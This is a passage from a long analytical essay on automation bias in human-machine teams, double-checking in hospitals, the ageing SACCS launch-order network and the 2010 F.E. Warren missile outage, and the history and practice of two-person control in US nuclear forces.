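Telling participants that they must verify every recommendation had no significant effect on their errors, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one on the screen. Training that explained automation bias and how to prevent it reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Participants who received this training still followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong recommendations (43%), compared with 3.84 under the standard instructions.

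This is probably because a recommendation gives a person something to question. When the aid fails to report an event, nothing prompts anyone to check, so people can catch the event only by monitoring everything constantly. If the same holds in military command, such training would do more to stop officers from believing false alarms than to help them notice attacks the software had missed.

NASA ran a parallel simulation with professional pilots and also found automation bias in two-person crews. Some crew members remembered signs of an engine fire that the simulator had never displayed. The simulation shows that experienced crews are susceptible, but it had no pilots flying alone for comparison, so the finding that a crew does no better than an individual comes from the experiment with students.

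The experiment also gave the second person a weaker role than two-person control does. The student co-pilot could point out a mistake but could not stop the pilot from pressing the button. But even the power to refuse helps only if someone notices the machine's error, and the pairs were bad at noticing errors.

### Going back to manual work

Other experimenters have varied how much of a task the machine does, which bears more directly on how far a military should de-automate. In their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues had 56 engineering students manage faults in the simulated life-support system. Some worked without help, and the rest had one of three aids. One aid only diagnosed the fault, another also listed the right actions, and the most automated carried out those actions once the student confirmed them.

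The students performed better and had a lighter workload with the aids than when working by hand. Only those with the most automated aid had trouble when they had to go back to working without it, but automation bias appeared with every aid. People who use an aid that only diagnoses may therefore stay able to act but lose the habit of checking the diagnosis.

Two earlier experiments that Manzey and colleagues review did find a difference. In one, pilots in a simulator dealt with ice on the wings or tail, and in the other, participants made command-and-control decisions. In both, accurate automated aids improved decisions, but inaccurate aids led to worse decisions than having no aid. Inaccurate aids did more harm when they recommended what to do than when they only described the situation.

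Researchers call the general pattern the lumberjack effect, since the taller the tree, the harder it falls. More automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues tested this in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which they recount in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" stands for degree of automation). They ranked the systems within each experiment from least to most automated and correlated the ranks with performance. A correlation of +1 would mean that performance always rose with automation, and −1 that it always fell. The average correlation was +0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance when people had to take over after the automation failed.

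The pattern looked stronger in six experiments that compared software that analyses information with software that selects an action. The correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. Only two of the six experiments measured what happened after a breakdown, the life-support experiment just described and another from Manzey's laboratory, so the correlation is a limited guide to where to stop automating.

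Even if the boundary is real, it may be in an unhelpful place for nuclear command. A government could let software assess whether an attack is under way but forbid it to recommend a response. Officers would stay in practice at choosing responses, but they would still rely on the software to tell them whether they were under attack, and a false assessment would be the most dangerous error.

The lumberjack effect may also be weaker among professionals. In Jamieson and Skraaning's *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), licensed nuclear power crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator. More automation did not worsen the crews' handling of failures, and it improved their situation awareness (their grasp of what was happening in the plant), which the lumberjack effect would have reduced. In a separate reply to a critic, Jamieson and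 Skraaning endorsed Perrow's view that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, which would make it risky to generalise from small laboratory tasks.

Wickens and his co-authors objected that the crews had faced the wrong kind of failure, because a valve in the plant failed while the software helping them kept working. Software that helps people manage faults should improve their handling of a faulty valve. They added that the test of situation awareness covered which readings were important but not what the readings currently were. With eight crews in each ordering of the conditions, the experiment might also have been too small to detect a real difference. The crews also reported feeling more out of touch with the process as automation increased.

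The objection about the valve is serious because the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation itself fails. But Wickens and colleagues also concede that their meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and they regard the question as open. The evidence that heavy automation makes people worse at taking over is therefore reasonable for novices on simplified tasks but thin for trained crews.

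Research on airline pilots suggests that automation erodes thinking skills more than manual ones. In a simulator study described by Inside Science, Stephen Casner's team switched off cockpit automation in stages. With everything off, the pilots had to keep track in their heads of where they were and where they should be going. Their hand-flying held up fairly well, but these thinking skills had eroded. Casner said that pilots lose such skills if they don't use them, and his team recommended extra practice in the air or in simulators. Bainbridge had worried about the loss of both manual dexterity and knowledge. An officer who assesses missile warnings needs very little dexterity and depends on the thinking skills that seem to fade fastest.

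### An aid that disappears and an aid that misleads

A manual fallback depends on people knowing when they need it. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, tested what happens when they don't. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated process, and most had an aid that worked perfectly for several trials. Then, without warning, the aid disappeared for one group and gave another a wrong answer. A control group never had an aid.

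The automated aid made participants' diagnoses faster and more accurate and reduced their workload when it was correct. They took longer and were somewhat less accurate when it became unavailable, and their accuracy fell much further when it was wrong.

When an aid is missing, people know they have to do the work themselves, so they examine the evidence, although they may be slow and out of practice. A wrong answer from an aid looks just like the correct ones that came before it, so people have no reason to check the evidence. If they do check, the answer may still bias how they interpret what they find, as it did for the participants in the life-support experiment who discounted contradictory readings.

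Exercises in which an instructor switches off the computers rehearse only the milder failure, in which the equipment stops working. In the more damaging failure, the equipment appears to be working, and somebody has to decide under pressure that it is wrong. This weakens the case for treating a manual fallback as a general safeguard. People who always do some of the assessment by hand are better placed to make that decision because they can compare their own answer with the machine's, provided they work theirs out first.

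Wickens and colleagues recommend that decision aids show when they are less confident. This should help with ambiguous data, provided the software's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. It would not help when an enemy supplies forged data that looks clear and consistent.

### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals offer a much larger test of second checkers than any laboratory. Many require two nurses to verify the patient, drug and dose before giving certain medicines. This procedure resembles two-person control, and nurses do it often enough for researchers to count the errors that both nurses miss.

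The clearest evidence in favour of a second checker comes from an older trial by Kruse and colleagues. Wards with two nurses checking had 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses, against 2.98 with one nurse. The second nurse reduced errors by 29%, or roughly one error for every 1,160 doses. This is worthwhile where a wrong dose can kill, but far less than the 90% reduction expected if the nurses checked independently and each missed one error in ten.

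Westbrook and colleagues found a likely explanation when they observed nurses in a children's hospital. The nurses carried out the required double-check more than 90% of the time, but only about 1% of the checks were independent. In nearly all the others, the first nurse had influenced the second, for instance by stating the dose before asking for confirmation. These checks did not significantly reduce errors.

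The study included too few independent checks to show whether such checks prevent errors. It does show that an organisation can enforce a two-person rule, record high compliance and still get little protection, because the records show that two people took part but not whether both thought about the dose.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies, most of them on why nurses follow or skip the procedure. They cite observational studies in which adherence ranged from about 50% to almost 100%. Nurses skipped checks when they were busy, when no colleague was free, or when they thought the risk was low. The review also describes subtler problems, such as each nurse relying on the other and junior nurses hesitating to question a senior colleague's work. It repeats an earlier review's conclusion that there is too little evidence to say whether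 double-checking reduces errors compared with a single check. The earlier review found only three good-quality studies. One found a significant association between double-checking and fewer errors, one found no such association, and the third measured only adherence.

Reminders, training with feedback and barcode systems that audit the checks all appeared to improve adherence, although the evaluations were limited. Zhao and colleagues recommend that hospitals define what an independent check is, require one mainly in higher-risk situations, and provide the staff and time for it. Their advice to require fewer checks goes against the common instinct to add one after every accident, but people can more easily keep a check independent when they perform it less often.

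The barcode systems also complicate the choice between people and machines, because they make a manual safeguard more dependable by recording whether anyone used it. Removing all the technology from the ward would remove that record too.

### Reliance on AI advice

The cockpit aids of the 1990s gave short messages about gauges, whereas current AI systems give fluent advice on almost any subject. Two lines of research have begun to measure how people respond to this advice.

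In a survey experiment on national security decisions, Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could revise their answer after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge of AI were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

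If officers follow the same pattern, a brief introductory course on AI could make them more trusting without improving their judgment. The task's difficulty, the participants' overconfidence and a description of the adviser as highly competent also affected whether they changed their answers. But the participants were members of the public answering a questionnaire, with no training in identifying aircraft and nothing at stake.

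Shaw and Nave, of the Wharton School, published experiments in 2026 in which people could consult a language model while solving reasoning puzzles whose intuitive answers are wrong. The researchers secretly controlled whether the model's answers were right. Compared with people who had no model, participants scored about 25 percentage points higher when the model was right and about 15 points lower when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this reliance on the model "cognitive surrender". Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback reduced it but did not eliminate it.

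On those figures, the model would raise the average score if it was right more than about 38% of the time, whereas the aid in Skitka's simulator had to be right about 80% of the time to be worth having. The main difference is how well people did without help. Skitka's unaided students got almost all of the twelve critical events right, so bad advice could lower their scores a lot. Many of the people attempting the puzzles would have got them wrong even without bad advice. The case for leaving a task to people is therefore strongest where they already do it well, and weak where they are close to guessing.

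As AI systems become more accurate, their users may become less prepared for the errors that remain. In the life-support experiments, seeing an aid fail was one of the few things that made people check it, and users of a very accurate system will rarely see it fail. Fewer errors will do less harm if people's reliance on the system stays the same, but if people check it less, whether total harm rises or falls depends on how bad the remaining errors are. The puzzle experiments cannot measure this because they count every mistake the same.

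### What carries over to a launch crew

Most of this evidence comes from students. Fourteen of the 18 experiments behind the lumberjack effect used them, and one of the other four recruited Air Force personnel who were new to the experimental task. Missile crews have months of training, regular evaluations and a far stronger reason to be careful than students earning course credit.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experimental literature and found complacency among experts as well as novices, especially when several tasks competed for their attention. Practice alone did not overcome it. The pilots who shut down engines because of false fire warnings were also professionals. There is good reason to expect some automation bias in a launch crew, but little basis for predicting how much, because a figure such as 65% for following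 wrong advice comes from a particular group of students using a particular aid.

The experiments also differ from real warning duty in how often errors occur. Skitka's aid failed a dozen times in little more than an hour, because researchers need enough failures to analyze. A warning officer may serve for years without seeing a serious false alarm. Bainbridge noted that it is hard to keep watching a display on which little happens, which suggests that the officer would do worse than the students. On the other hand, such a rare alarm might get far more scrutiny than a routine prompt about a gauge. No short experiment can show which effect would be larger.

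The US nuclear power regulator, the NRC, has partly addressed such problems by drawing on controlled experiments with licensed operators, records of their training sessions and laboratory studies of novices, and it treats each source as having its own strengths and weaknesses. A military could gather similar evidence in its own simulators by inserting a false warning into some exercises and removing the software from others, then comparing pairs who share one display with pairs who work from separate data.

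Nurses are at least professionals doing real work, but their circumstances differ from those of a launch crew. A nurse may have to find a colleague during a busy shift, while a launch crew is already together and cannot proceed without both members. Skipped checks should therefore be much less of a problem in a missile silo. But checks made without independent thought could be just as common there, particularly if both officers are reading the same message and one outranks the other.

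Hospital studies also measure only honest mistakes, so they don't show how well a second person deters someone who intends harm. They don't account for the value of speed either. A nurse who stops to query a dose usually delays one patient's medicine by a few minutes, and a researcher would count that as the procedure working. In a launch crew, the same hesitation might cause a valid order to fail, and a trial that counted only wrong actions would miss that failure.

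## Old computers kept in nuclear command

SACCS, the Air Force network that carries launch orders to missile crews, is the best-known example of old technology in nuclear command. Engineers designed security into the network when it was new, and the Air Force kept it for decades mostly because it still worked and was cheap to run. This history only partly supports the common claim that SACCS proves a military can protect its most dangerous weapons by declining to modernise.

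### How SACCS became obsolete

SACCS began as an ambitious automation project. In 1956 Gen. Curtis LeMay, the head of Strategic Air Command, saw a need for better command and control, and the Air Force fielded the first version of the network in 1963. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Automated Command Control System*, work on replacing the ageing hardware had begun by the mid-1970s. The new version entered service in 1988 and cost nearly $1 billion. It had to deliver an emergency action message from one end of the network to the other within 15 seconds, and it also carried intelligence, damage reports and new targeting instructions.

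This version ran on the IBM Series/1, a minicomputer that went on sale in 1976. The Conversation's *Would you trust your nuclear missiles to a floppy disk* pointed out that by 2016 a hobbyist could buy a circuit board of about the same power for a few pounds. The eight-inch floppy disks held 80 kilobytes each, or roughly 13,000 words of plain text.

Most Americans first heard of the disks in April 2014, when a CBS News crew visited an underground control centre in Wyoming for *Who's minding the nukes* (2014). One of the two officers on duty, aged 23, said she had never seen such a disk until she joined the missile force.

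Two years later the GAO examined old computers across the government. GAO's *Information Technology* (2016) listed SACCS as 53 years old, counting from 1963, although its computers were of 1970s design. The system had 175 users and cost $5.6 million that year. Defense officials told the auditors that the equipment was at the end of its useful life and spare parts were hard to find. Its software was written in assembly language, which usually ties a program to one make of computer.

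The Pentagon planned to replace the disks with secure digital cards by September 2017 and the whole system in fiscal year 2020, for about $60 million. Solid-state storage replaced the disks in June 2019, almost two years late. An Air Force spokesman quoted in *Update complete* said that the change had greatly increased message storage and improved operators' response times. In October 2019, the first month of fiscal 2020, officers told Insinna only that the Air Force was seeking a replacement for the whole system.

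### What made the network hard to attack

SACCS has no IP address, which rules out a direct attack from the internet, as Lt. Col. Rossi said, but this is weaker protection than an air gap. In the late 1990s the system had 93 active sites and connections to six outside systems, including the Air Force's weather centre and a general military message network, according to the Federation of American Scientists. An intruder who had already broken into one of those outside systems might have found a way into SACCS. The connections may have changed since then, but SACCS is not necessarily more isolated, because Rossi acknowledged recent improvements to "speed or connectivity".

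Lin argues instead that old systems are safer because hardly anyone knows how to access them. In The Record's 2022 article *Are America's nuclear systems so old they're un-hackable*, he said that, on the current assessment, nuclear command and control was "mostly robust" against cyber threats. But the Series/1 was a commercial product, and the same article reports that spare parts often came from eBay, where a foreign intelligence service could presumably buy them too. Obscurity should deter a casual hacker much more than a government willing to spend years on one target, and such governments have crossed air gaps elsewhere.

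Some of the network's security came from its software design, not its age. *Best Available Technologies (BATs) for Computer Security* (Landwehr, 1981), a survey of American projects to build secure computers, lists the 1988 version of SACCS, then still under development, as a communications processor built around a security kernel. A security kernel is a small part of the software that checks every attempt by a program to reach data. It must be tamperproof and correct, and its correctness is easier to establish when it is small. The developers also wrote a formal specification, a mathematically precise statement of what the system should do.

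This was a deliberate safety choice, but the people who made it were buying a computer that was current at the time. Computers of that era were not inherently hard to break into, and Landwehr knew of no serious penetration attempt that had failed. His survey came too early to show how well the SACCS kernel worked in practice, but it suggests that a military could have a small, carefully specified program without relying on obsolete hardware whose parts are hard to find.

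Insinna reports that young Air Force programmers were constantly rewriting the software, including the screens that launch crews use. The benefit of long familiarity therefore applied much more to the circuits than to the code.

Age can also make a computer easier to attack. All 12 agencies that GAO examined in 2016 were using operating systems or components that their makers no longer supported. The Defense Department was one of five agencies still running Microsoft operating systems from the 1980s and 1990s, more than a decade after the company had stopped supporting them. Once support for a widely used product ends, attackers still know its weaknesses but nobody fixes them. SACCS was safer because it was rare and mostly isolated, but other old computers may be neither.

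### Design, delay or thrift

The best evidence that the Air Force kept SACCS on purpose comes from Maj. Gen. Jack Weinstein, who commanded the missile force in 2014. He told CBS News that cyber engineers had analysed the entire network a few years earlier and found it extremely secure. When the reporter asked whether the engineers had recommended keeping it as it was, he answered, "For right now, yes."

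Around 2010, engineers considered the security of the old equipment and advised against changing it yet. This was a real decision, though a provisional one. It came about two decades after the network entered service, so it doesn't explain why the equipment had survived until then. Weinstein also did not say what alternative, if any, the engineers had compared it with.

A Pentagon spokeswoman gave a more modest explanation in 2016: "This system remains in use because, in short, it still works." In the same statement, which Fox News carried, the department said it would replace the floppy drives because of "obsolescence concerns". GAO had recommended that the department plan to modernise or replace its legacy systems. In its reply, the department partly agreed and described the hundreds of systems it had already upgraded or retired. It did not argue that some old systems were safer left alone,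 although the reply would have been a natural place to do so. Officials may not have wanted to discuss nuclear equipment in a public letter.

Cost also favoured keeping the old system. At $5.6 million a year, the Air Force could run SACCS for almost eleven years for the price of the $60 million replacement. Other agencies faced similar incentives. About three-quarters of federal spending on information technology went on operating and maintaining existing systems, and annual spending on new development was set to fall by $7.3 billion between 2010 and 2017. Alonso-Zaldivar (2016) explained in *Government wastes billions of dollars on old computers, report says* that the rising cost of upkeep was taking money from modernisation.

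The television visit also revealed old equipment that nobody could defend as a precaution. A door meant to protect the control centre's corridor from a nuclear blast had been out of action for years because of a broken part, and a crowbar held it open. Crews could barely hear each other on the analogue phones. The floppy disks were in the same building and under the same maintenance budget, so they probably weren't kept as a precaution either.

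One detail in the GAO audit, however, suggests that leaving SACCS alone may have been partly a choice. Compass, a Defense Department war-planning system, was only a year younger than SACCS by the same way of counting, but by 2016 it was running on a Windows server from 2008. The Pentagon could evidently update an old command system when it wanted to. But a planning tool is probably much easier to update than a network that must be ready to carry a launch order at any moment.

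On balance, delay and thrift explain most of the network's long life, and the security review gave the Air Force a good reason not to hurry. By July 2019 the department had published a strategy for eliminating or upgrading its legacy technology, and GAO closed its recommendation as implemented. As of February 2026, the White House budget office had still not required agencies to identify all their legacy systems. Such a list would help advocates of de-automation as well as modernisers, because officials could use it to record which old systems provided some protection.

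All of this evidence is American, so it can't show whether other nuclear powers kept old equipment more deliberately. Stories about Russian officials going back to typewriters for secret documents would not show this either, even if they were true, because protecting documents from electronic theft is a different problem from getting genuine orders to missile crews and blocking false ones.

### How old equipment fails

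The most obvious problem with keeping an old system is finding parts. Col. Carl Jones, who showed the television crew around the Wyoming missile fields, said that manufacturers no longer made many of the items in the control centres, so his people had to work out how to make them and then see whether they worked. Every such repair puts a new and largely untested part into a system whose main advantage is supposed to be its long record. Second-hand parts avoid that problem, but the buyer may not know who has handled them, and a saboteur could tamper with one without going near a network.

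Repairs are also slow. When a circuit board fails in a modern computer, a technician replaces it. On SACCS, Insinna found, a technician might spend hours at a microscope replacing a single copper wire that ran through the board. Airmen diagnosed the fault and passed the component to civilian specialists, some of whom had done the work for more than a decade. The Air Force had hired civilians because airmen would have needed years of training to reach the same standard. This arrangement can work well in peacetime, but it means the "always" half of the always/never requirement depends on a few people who might retire, fall ill or be unable to reach the base in a war.

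Scarce expertise also weakens two-person control. If only one of the two people understands the circuit board, the other can watch the work but can't check it. Lin's point that very few people know these systems is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because the shortage affects defenders as well as attackers.

Old programs can also have quirks and special cases that users rely on but nobody wrote down, and that no current employee knows about until someone tries to build a replacement. The Department of Veterans Affairs had this sort of difficulty replacing a timekeeping and personnel system from 1963. Its officials told GAO that the replacement was $14.8 million over budget and would not cover all of the old system's functions, so they might have to keep the old one running indefinitely. Overlooking a function in a payroll system causes pay errors, but in a launch network it might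 stop a message from arriving.

A new computer can emulate an old one, imitating it closely enough to run its software unchanged. An article in The Conversation proposed this for SACCS. Emulation would solve the shortage of parts and preserve the program's behaviour, including behaviour that nobody understands. But the imitation has to be exact, and engineers would have to remove or disable the extra functions of the modern hardware.

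The owner of an old system must eventually replace it, and waiting makes this harder. Oakes says that the core of SACCS had been running without interruption in the same place for more than 40 years when the Air Force began building it a new data centre. That figure is hard to reconcile with Landwehr's description of an unfinished network in 1981, but even 30 years would be a long time. A fault that appears only when a machine restarts will stay hidden for as long as the machine keeps running. The veterans who know the old equipment are best able to deal with such a fault, and the longer the replacement takes, the fewer of them will be left.

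The Air Force can reduce the danger by running the old and new systems side by side until it trusts the new one. Paying for both systems and finding staff who understand both is expensive, and the Air Force kept the old system partly to save money.

### The 2010 outage at F.E. Warren

Early on 23 October 2010, launch crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles, a third of the missiles at the base and a ninth of all American intercontinental ballistic missiles. The outage lasted nearly 45 minutes, according to *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010).

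Each control centre in a missile squadron communicates with the missiles in its own time slot. Lt. Col. John Thomas, an Air Force spokesman, said that one centre had apparently communicated outside its slot, so the crews received information they could not verify. Lt. Gen. Frank Klotz, who headed Air Force Global Strike Command, blamed an equipment malfunction in that centre. He said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Closer to the Root Cause* that normal monitoring of the missiles returned once crews could isolate the centre and shut it down. Investigators suspected a part small enough to hold in one hand, though Thomas told the Associated Press, in *Air Force teams working to isolate missile glitch*, that the problem might instead be how the part was installed.

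The Air Force said it never lost the ability to launch the missiles. An airborne control centre could have taken over on the President's orders, and other backup systems were working. Security teams spent several hours visiting all 50 launch sites to check that nobody had interfered with them. Officials found no sign of a malicious cause and said the incident was not a significant breach of nuclear security. They reached these conclusions within days, while the technical analysis was still under way. Weinstein later called the loss of monitoring serious but not dangerous, because of the weapons' own safety features.

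The outage is a useful test of the case for old systems because the equipment had so many of their supposed advantages. It had been in service for decades and had no internet connection, and nobody attacked it. One faulty component still cut off reports from 50 missiles, because the control centres shared a channel that any of them could disrupt. Perrow warned about this kind of tight coupling, which does not depend on how modern the parts are.

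Long experience hadn't removed the weakness either. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Air Force technical experts thought the problem resembled ones in the late 1990s at Malmstrom and Minot, the two other missile bases. If they were right, the missile force had known about this type of fault for more than ten years. Operators who learn an old system's faults may live with them instead of fixing them.

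The manual fallback worked in that people eventually inspected every site, but the inspection took several times as long as the outage. Remote monitoring is partly meant to alert crews quickly to problems at unmanned silos, and for most of an hour they had no dependable substitute for it. The outage therefore weakened the "never" half of the always/never requirement, though the missiles could still be launched. More automation might have helped, such as a device that automatically disconnected any control centre that transmitted out of turn.

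### Replacing the missiles and their networks

The Air Force is slowly replacing much of this equipment. Gebara (2026) told Congress in April 2026 that the service was comprehensively renewing its nuclear forces, from the missiles and aircraft to the command and communications systems. Gen. Davis, the head of Global Strike Command, said the Minuteman III had by then been on alert for 55 years.

Northrop Grumman is building the Minuteman III's successor, Sentinel. The project includes more than 600 new facilities across five states, including silos and command centres, so the Air Force will replace the control system as well as the missile. In January 2024, rising costs triggered a Nunn-McCurdy breach, which legally requires the Pentagon to justify a programme to Congress or end it. In February 2026, GAO warned that software delays and longer reliance on the Minuteman III were both significant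 risks, according to Military Times' *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* (2026).

GAO described Sentinel as "software-intensive" and said the software was progressing more slowly than expected. Programme officials doubted that the contractor could finish the software on time, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Sentinel software development “slower than anticipated,” GAO says* (2026). By July the restructuring was still going on, and GAO still saw major problems with cost, schedule and design, as Defense Daily reported in *GAO: Nuclear Modernization Programs Show Mixed Progress*. The Minuteman III may have to serve until 2050, according to the headline of Defense-Aerospace's *GAO report shows Minuteman III may remain in service until 2050*.

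The United States could therefore be operating some of its oldest nuclear equipment for another quarter of a century, mainly because the new software is late and the new silos are expensive. This restraint, again by default, keeps the old protections against network attack for longer but also prolongs the shortages of parts and skills. For some of those years, crews and technicians will have to support two generations of missile at once. Defense-Aerospace adds that the restructuring has reset the schedules for Sentinel's command interfaces and cybersecurity approval. Engineers will have to test the launch sites, communications and command chain together, because a change in one can cause problems in another.

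The communications networks face a similar transition. The Air Force has about 70% of the Defense Department's NC3 systems. An earlier GAO review found that it understood the systems' short-term needs better than their long-term ones, according to *GAO: Air Force Needs to Focus Sustainment of Nuclear Command* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. The commercial technology planned for SACCS is easier to repair and to staff, but far more people know how to attack it. Defenders will have to detect attacks and respond in time, whereas the old arrangement blocked most intruders without anyone having to notice them.

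Hayat Alvi, a professor at the US Naval War College speaking for herself, told The Record that changing systems that have worked for decades invites new risks and sabotage. John Lauder, a former head of the CIA's Nonproliferation Center, replied in the same article that the equipment is past its design life and that new technology could help prevent human mistakes. Alvi is probably right about the risks of changing systems, but her advice works only while someone can still repair the old machines, and the GAO audit suggests repairs were already becoming difficult in 2016.

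Lin shares Danzig's worry about extra functions, and said that people who have a computer always want it to do more. The designers of the 1988 network faced the same temptation, but their machine could hold very little. Their successors have no such limit, so they will have to refuse functions that the hardware could easily support, including some that use AI.

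## Two-person control in nuclear forces

Armed forces adopted two-person control on purpose and have kept it while changing much of the equipment around it, whereas the SACCS floppy disks lasted so long mostly because nobody had replaced them. The practice is also far older than nuclear weapons.

### From bank vaults to missile silos

Pedersen (2017), in *Two-Person Control*, a history for Sandia National Laboratories, traces the practice to the protection of money. In 1855 a British railway company was carrying gold from London towards Paris in safes with two locks, each with its own key. The company kept the keys off the train so that nobody on board could open the safes. A career criminal still got copies because railway staff failed to protect the keys. An employee gave him a wax impression of one, and he made an impression of the other after a railway worker left it in an unlocked cupboard.

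In 1904 a committee of the American Bankers' Association recommended that two people be present whenever a safe-deposit company opened or closed its vault. The committee was mainly worried about liability if a customer claimed something had gone missing. It complained that attendants often handled both keys to a box, sometimes while the customer was out of sight. By 1914 one company was assuring the courts that opening a box required "the joint act of the customer and the Company".

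Pedersen found no document explaining how the practice spread from banks to the armed forces. His earliest nuclear source is President Kennedy's June 1962 memorandum about locks for American weapons in NATO. It has an attachment on the locks by Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who wanted them to stop "an individual psychotic", American or allied troops acting without orders in a crisis or battle, and any group or foreign power that seized a weapon.

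Banks also learned that a two-person rule offers little protection against coercion. In 1983 robbers at the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow poured flammable liquid over the two guards who held the keys and combinations to the vault, and stole three tons of gold. An employee had told them which guards to threaten. A missile crew could face the same threat, although it is much harder to reach because it works underground behind several layers of security.

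### A second person who can recognise an error

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) requires at least two authorised people for work on nuclear weapons and their critical components. Each must know the task's safety requirements and be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure".

The requirement that each person be able to detect errors seems to have developed over time. Pedersen found a two-man rule for access to nuclear material in a 1979 report for the Navy, but the explicit requirement to detect errors appeared only in later Air Force instructions. The current instruction also bars two people with only interim certification from forming a team. It counts a violation whenever a lone person has had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if no tampering occurred.

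The Air Force also now claims less for the two-person rule. In 2013 the rule's stated purpose was "to make sure that a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act", according to The President and the Bomb's *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)*. By 2020 it was to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such an act. The newer wording is more realistic, since the second person can be distracted or wrong.

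Software can make a second person's check more independent. Pedersen describes an experimental system for computer administrators in which two people must make the same change separately, and the computer accepts it only if their versions match. When the researchers asked users to plant a hidden way into the system, each user chose a different method, so the computer caught them all. This is a much stronger check than asking a second person to approve the first person's work, which is how most nurses in the hospital study double-checked medicines. But it depends on a machine, as hospital barcode systems do.

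A machine may sometimes be a better observer than a second person. In 2009 a Defense Science Board task force considered the two-person rule for military laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. It found that video monitoring could be better at detecting and deterring wrongdoing, and that having a second person in the room was costly and put that person in physical danger. It still thought the rule might help against insiders. But a camera only records what happens, so someone competent still has to recognise a wrong act on the screen.

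### How a missile crew shares control

A Minuteman crew consists of two officers in an underground control centre. They keep their launch keys and the documents for authenticating orders in a red box with two combination locks, one for each officer. According to *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training*, which relies largely on the recollections of a retired chief master sergeant, neither officer can open the box alone. This prevents a single disloyal or unstable officer from getting the keys. At every changeover, the crews inspect seals on the launch panels to check whether anyone has tampered with the panels.

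The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) requires both officers to authenticate a launch order before they act on it. Nobody may see the codes used to check the order until the order arrives. Authentication protects against forged or garbled messages, and requiring both officers to do it protects against one of them misreading or inventing an order.

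The officers must then turn their launch switches at the same time. Wellerstein explains in *Two-man rule* (2018) that American silos enforce the rule by placing the keys too far apart for one person to turn both. This protects against an officer who has overpowered a colleague or obtained both keys.

Two officers in the same control centre could still conspire or make the same mistake. Wiese explains in *The myth of the big red button* that they therefore cast only one "launch vote" when they turn their keys, and that a launch takes two votes from separate crews. Other crews can also cancel a launch command. The Air Force rules normally require at least two control centres to monitor each missile and be able to stop it. If one centre can launch a missile and no other can monitor and stop it, someone must go to the silo and make the missile safe by hand.

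The rules set a timer of at least 30 minutes after a single crew's vote so that other centres have time to notice the command and cancel it. This implies that one crew's vote could eventually take effect if nobody cancelled it, although an officer told Wiese that "One crew can't launch by themselves". Such an arrangement would help a lone surviving crew carry out a valid order after an attack had destroyed the other centres, but protection against a rogue crew would depend on the other crews being alive and alert.

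The system also prevents a single casualty or dissenter from stopping an authorised launch, because several control centres can together override one that tries to block it. This is closer to requiring any two of several people to act than to requiring both of two, so it meets both halves of the always/never requirement better than the crew's two keys would alone.

For much of a shift, though, only one officer may be awake. The rules allow one to sleep at a time unless the box of authentication documents is open, the blast door is unsecured, or a visitor is present (with an exception for some senior commanders). During that time, locks and seals provide much of the protection that the sleeping officer would provide if awake.

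### Screening and coded locks

Two-person control assumes that two people will rarely both act wrongly at the same time. To reduce that risk, the Air Force screens everyone who works with nuclear weapons. Candidates for crew duty undergo a background investigation and a review of their medical records. Commanders may temporarily remove people from duty because of a bereavement, money trouble or medication that affects alertness. Colleagues must report worrying behaviour.

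Wiese says that the screening is also meant to exclude people less likely to turn their keys when ordered. This supports the "always" half of the requirement, but it might also exclude officers who would question a mistaken order.

It is hard to know how well such screening works. Pedersen quotes a credit-reporting company's representative who told Oregon legislators in 2010 that the company had no research showing a statistical link between credit reports and fraud. Bruce Ivins, the Army researcher whom the FBI suspected of the 2001 anthrax mailings, had passed a reliability programme.

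Permissive action links, the coded locks that Wiesner's memorandum discussed, provide a safeguard that does not depend on the two people's honesty. Early versions were ordinary combination locks with two separate combinations. Later ones were electromechanical, and a two-person team entered codes through a portable box. If the code is held elsewhere, the two people cannot use the weapon even if they conspire, and an attacker cannot force them to reveal the code. On some models, two-person control also protects the code, because one person sets half of a new code and a second person sets the rest, so neither knows all of it.

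On its submarines, the Navy relied on more people instead of a coded lock. According to a Brookings Institution study that Pedersen cites, submarine missiles had no such locks, called permissive action links, as of 1987. A launch order was announced to the entire crew, and two teams of officers verified it. Until they had done so, people outside the launch sequence held the keys. The Navy considered an accidental launch very unlikely with so many people involved. A missile control centre has only two officers, so it would need more staff to copy this arrangement.

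### How practice departed from the rule

Bruce Blair, a launch officer in the early 1970s and later a Princeton researcher, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the coded lock on the Minuteman missile to eight zeros. He said the command worried more about delaying a valid launch than about an unauthorised one. When Blair told Robert McNamara, who had insisted on the locks as defense secretary, McNamara replied, "I am shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged", according to a passage reprinted in *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence*.

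The Air Force told Congress that no code of eight zeros had ever enabled a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). In a rebuttal the next year, Blair quoted a 1973 technical manual, under which the code switches would normally "be set at 00000000". The launch checklist included a step for turning a switch, but it had no step for entering an unlock code until March 1978.

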